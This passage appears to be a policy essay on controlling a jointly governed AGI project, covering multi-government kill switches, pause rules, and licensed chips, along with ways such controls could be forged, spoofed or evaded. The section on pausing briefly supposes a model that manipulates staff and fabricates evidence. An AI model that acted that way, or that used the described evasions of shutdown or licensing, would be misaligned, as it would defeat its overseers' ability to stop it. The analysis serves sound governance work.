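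The members could instead decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that such hardware could support international agreements on how countries deploy models, but cautions that it is not a complete solution. The attacks of autumn 2025 required physical possession of the machines, which the host country would have.

### Starting and stopping

MacAskill does not say how many leaders it would take to trigger a kill switch, or whether it would cut the power, erase the weights or destroy the chips. The number matters because a rule that makes a model difficult to start can also make it easy to shut down.

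Suppose five governments control a model that runs only while at least *k* of them approve, so any 6 − *k* of them can stop it by refusing. Each government has a 5% chance of being deceived in each dispute, and the governments judge separately. Deceived governments cause a false release if enough of them approve a model that should not run, and a false shutdown if enough of them refuse one that should.

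| Approvals needed to run | Members needed to stop it | False release | False shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 22.6% | Under 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Under 0.001% | 22.6% |

A hostile member has the same effect as a deceived one. If all five must approve, an absent member also counts as a refusal, so a country between governments could block a release that no member opposes. A lost key would make the refusal permanent, as it did in the cryptographers' election.

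The governments could require four approvals to decrypt the weights but let any one member shut the model down with a separate kill switch. This asymmetry is probably right, because a shutdown is easier to undo than a leak. But the one-member switch would bring back the 22.6% chance of a false shutdown. If the switch destroyed the chips, or if hospitals and power grids depended on the model, a false shutdown could also be a disaster.

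In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same note, MacAskill concedes that the US might not accept the kill switches. He mentions a milder variant in which each founding member owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. With five equal owners, one deceived government would destroy only a fifth of the computing power, but a government that was right about the danger could not stop the other four-fifths.

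### Pausing a project run by one country

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a more detailed way to handle false alarms, though for a project that the US government runs alone. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately through a designated contact. They might then have to justify the halt within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Toyota similarly lets any worker on its production lines pull a cable to stop the line.

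Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use a false safety concern to sabotage the project. Staff could instead submit requests for a quick review, but she worries that this would be too slow if an AI system could improve itself dangerously within hours or minutes. Her preferred rule limits the damage from a false alarm by keeping it short. If reviewers ended each false alarm within an hour, the project would lose at most 52 hours a year even with one every week.

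The contact would have to avoid interacting with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Such a model could itself be the source of the false evidence.

Resuming training after a pause would be harder than stopping it, because it would need a supermajority of the project's board. If a five-member board voted three to two to resume, the 60% in favor would fall short of two-thirds, so two members could keep the project paused even if the original alarm was false. The proposal gives the board the final decision on extending a pause, but has no rule for what happens if neither side has enough votes.

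Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks). This rules out remote shutdown, so even the president would have to give the order through the designated contact. Air-gapping would be harder for MacAskill's project, which needs both very strong security and kill switches for leaders in nine capitals. A remote switch requires a connection that an attacker might also use. Posting a representative at each site could avoid the need for a connection, but the representative would have to judge whether an urgent order from home was genuine.

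### Chips that need several governments' permission

A host government could also defeat a kill switch by blocking its signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off switch is a licence that expires. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small "guarantee processor", which could stop the chip from working without a valid licence. The authorities would shut the chip down by letting its licence expire. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building into each chip thousands of small circuits that would each independently require recent authorisation.

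A licence could require a signature from any one of several governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them. If one signature is enough, no rival can cut a country off by refusing to sign, but a single deceived government can keep a dangerous system running.

The same approach could govern rules about what the chips may do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, should all have to sign each change. The rules would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. But then one approver could threaten to let every chip in the world lock down, by refusing to sign, unless the others met its demands. It might already have found a way to free its own chips. To prevent this, they would let a smaller group of approvers,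 such as a majority, extend the current rules.

### Forged approvals, clocks and locations

**Forged approvals** are an obvious way to attack such a system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names licence forgery as a key risk, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists theft of authorisation keys among the possible attacks.

Aarne and Petrie describe a subtler problem that involves only genuine signatures. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter set of rules, but one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. If an extension needs only one signature, the chips there will accept it because they cannot detect that newer rules exist. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but with only three approvers, any two could then refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third. Chips could also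 prove which rules they are running, but a government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre. A third idea is to keep each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign conflicting approvals. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

**Clocks** determine when a licence expires. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests either a secure clock or a counter of the chip's operating cycles. With a counter, an owner can secretly leave chips idle and save their permitted use for later. Licences that unlock a fixed amount of computing work, described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), would presumably have the same weakness. Requiring owners to report their use might help.

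Even with a perfect clock, a shutdown takes effect only as licences run out. If licences last 90 days and their expiry dates are spread evenly, about half the chips will still be running 45 days after every government stops renewing licences. With one-day licences, all the chips would stop within a day, but a one-day breakdown at the licensing office would also stop them all.

**Location** can be another condition. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could show roughly where it is by timing messages exchanged with a trusted "landmark" server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip over fibre within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Adding delay can make a chip seem farther away but not closer. However, someone who extracted the chip's identity key could have a machine near the landmark answer in its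 place.

The landmark's operator could also abuse the system by ignoring a particular chip, which would then lock itself as if it had moved. Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding the chip's identity from the landmark and letting chips rely on several countries' landmarks. These measures protect owners from a false refusal, but if confirmation from any one landmark is enough, a single dishonest operator can vouch for a chip in the wrong place.

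### Physical control, speed and sovereignty

The most serious technical objection is that the host country physically controls the hardware. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a state that openly broke an agreement could assign thousands of experts to look for flaws. It might have to modify thousands or millions of chips to escape licensing on a large scale, but only one to steal secret data. Licences are therefore better suited to limiting large-scale computing than to protecting weights. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) makes a similar point about a simpler form of licensing that some existing chips could support within a year. Physical attacks could defeat it, but they might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

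A reader of Forethought's earlier report on Intelsat objected that a multilateral project would struggle to stop the technology from spreading. Divided custody partly addresses this problem for stored weights, since a thief would need parts from six members. It does not help once data centres in several countries are running the model.

Delay in a crisis is also hard to avoid. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, the US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one, but that was only the time one government needed to deliver a message to its own leader. Six governments would each have to receive a claim, check it and decide. If they took a day, a release meant to help with a fast-moving cyberattack might come too late.

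The political objection is that a government would be giving other countries power over its own computers. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would not accept being indefinitely unable to do frontier AI research. They suggest a minimum that nobody could revoke, under which small groups of chips would keep working whatever the approvers decided. This would protect ordinary users, but if the minimum contained a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a fix.

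Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. Chips would report what they had done but would not block anything, and governments would respond to cheating by other means. If one side cheated, the others could react at once, without first unlocking their own chips. No approver could shut down another country's chips on a false alarm, but a government that discovered a real danger abroad would have to persuade the host country to act.
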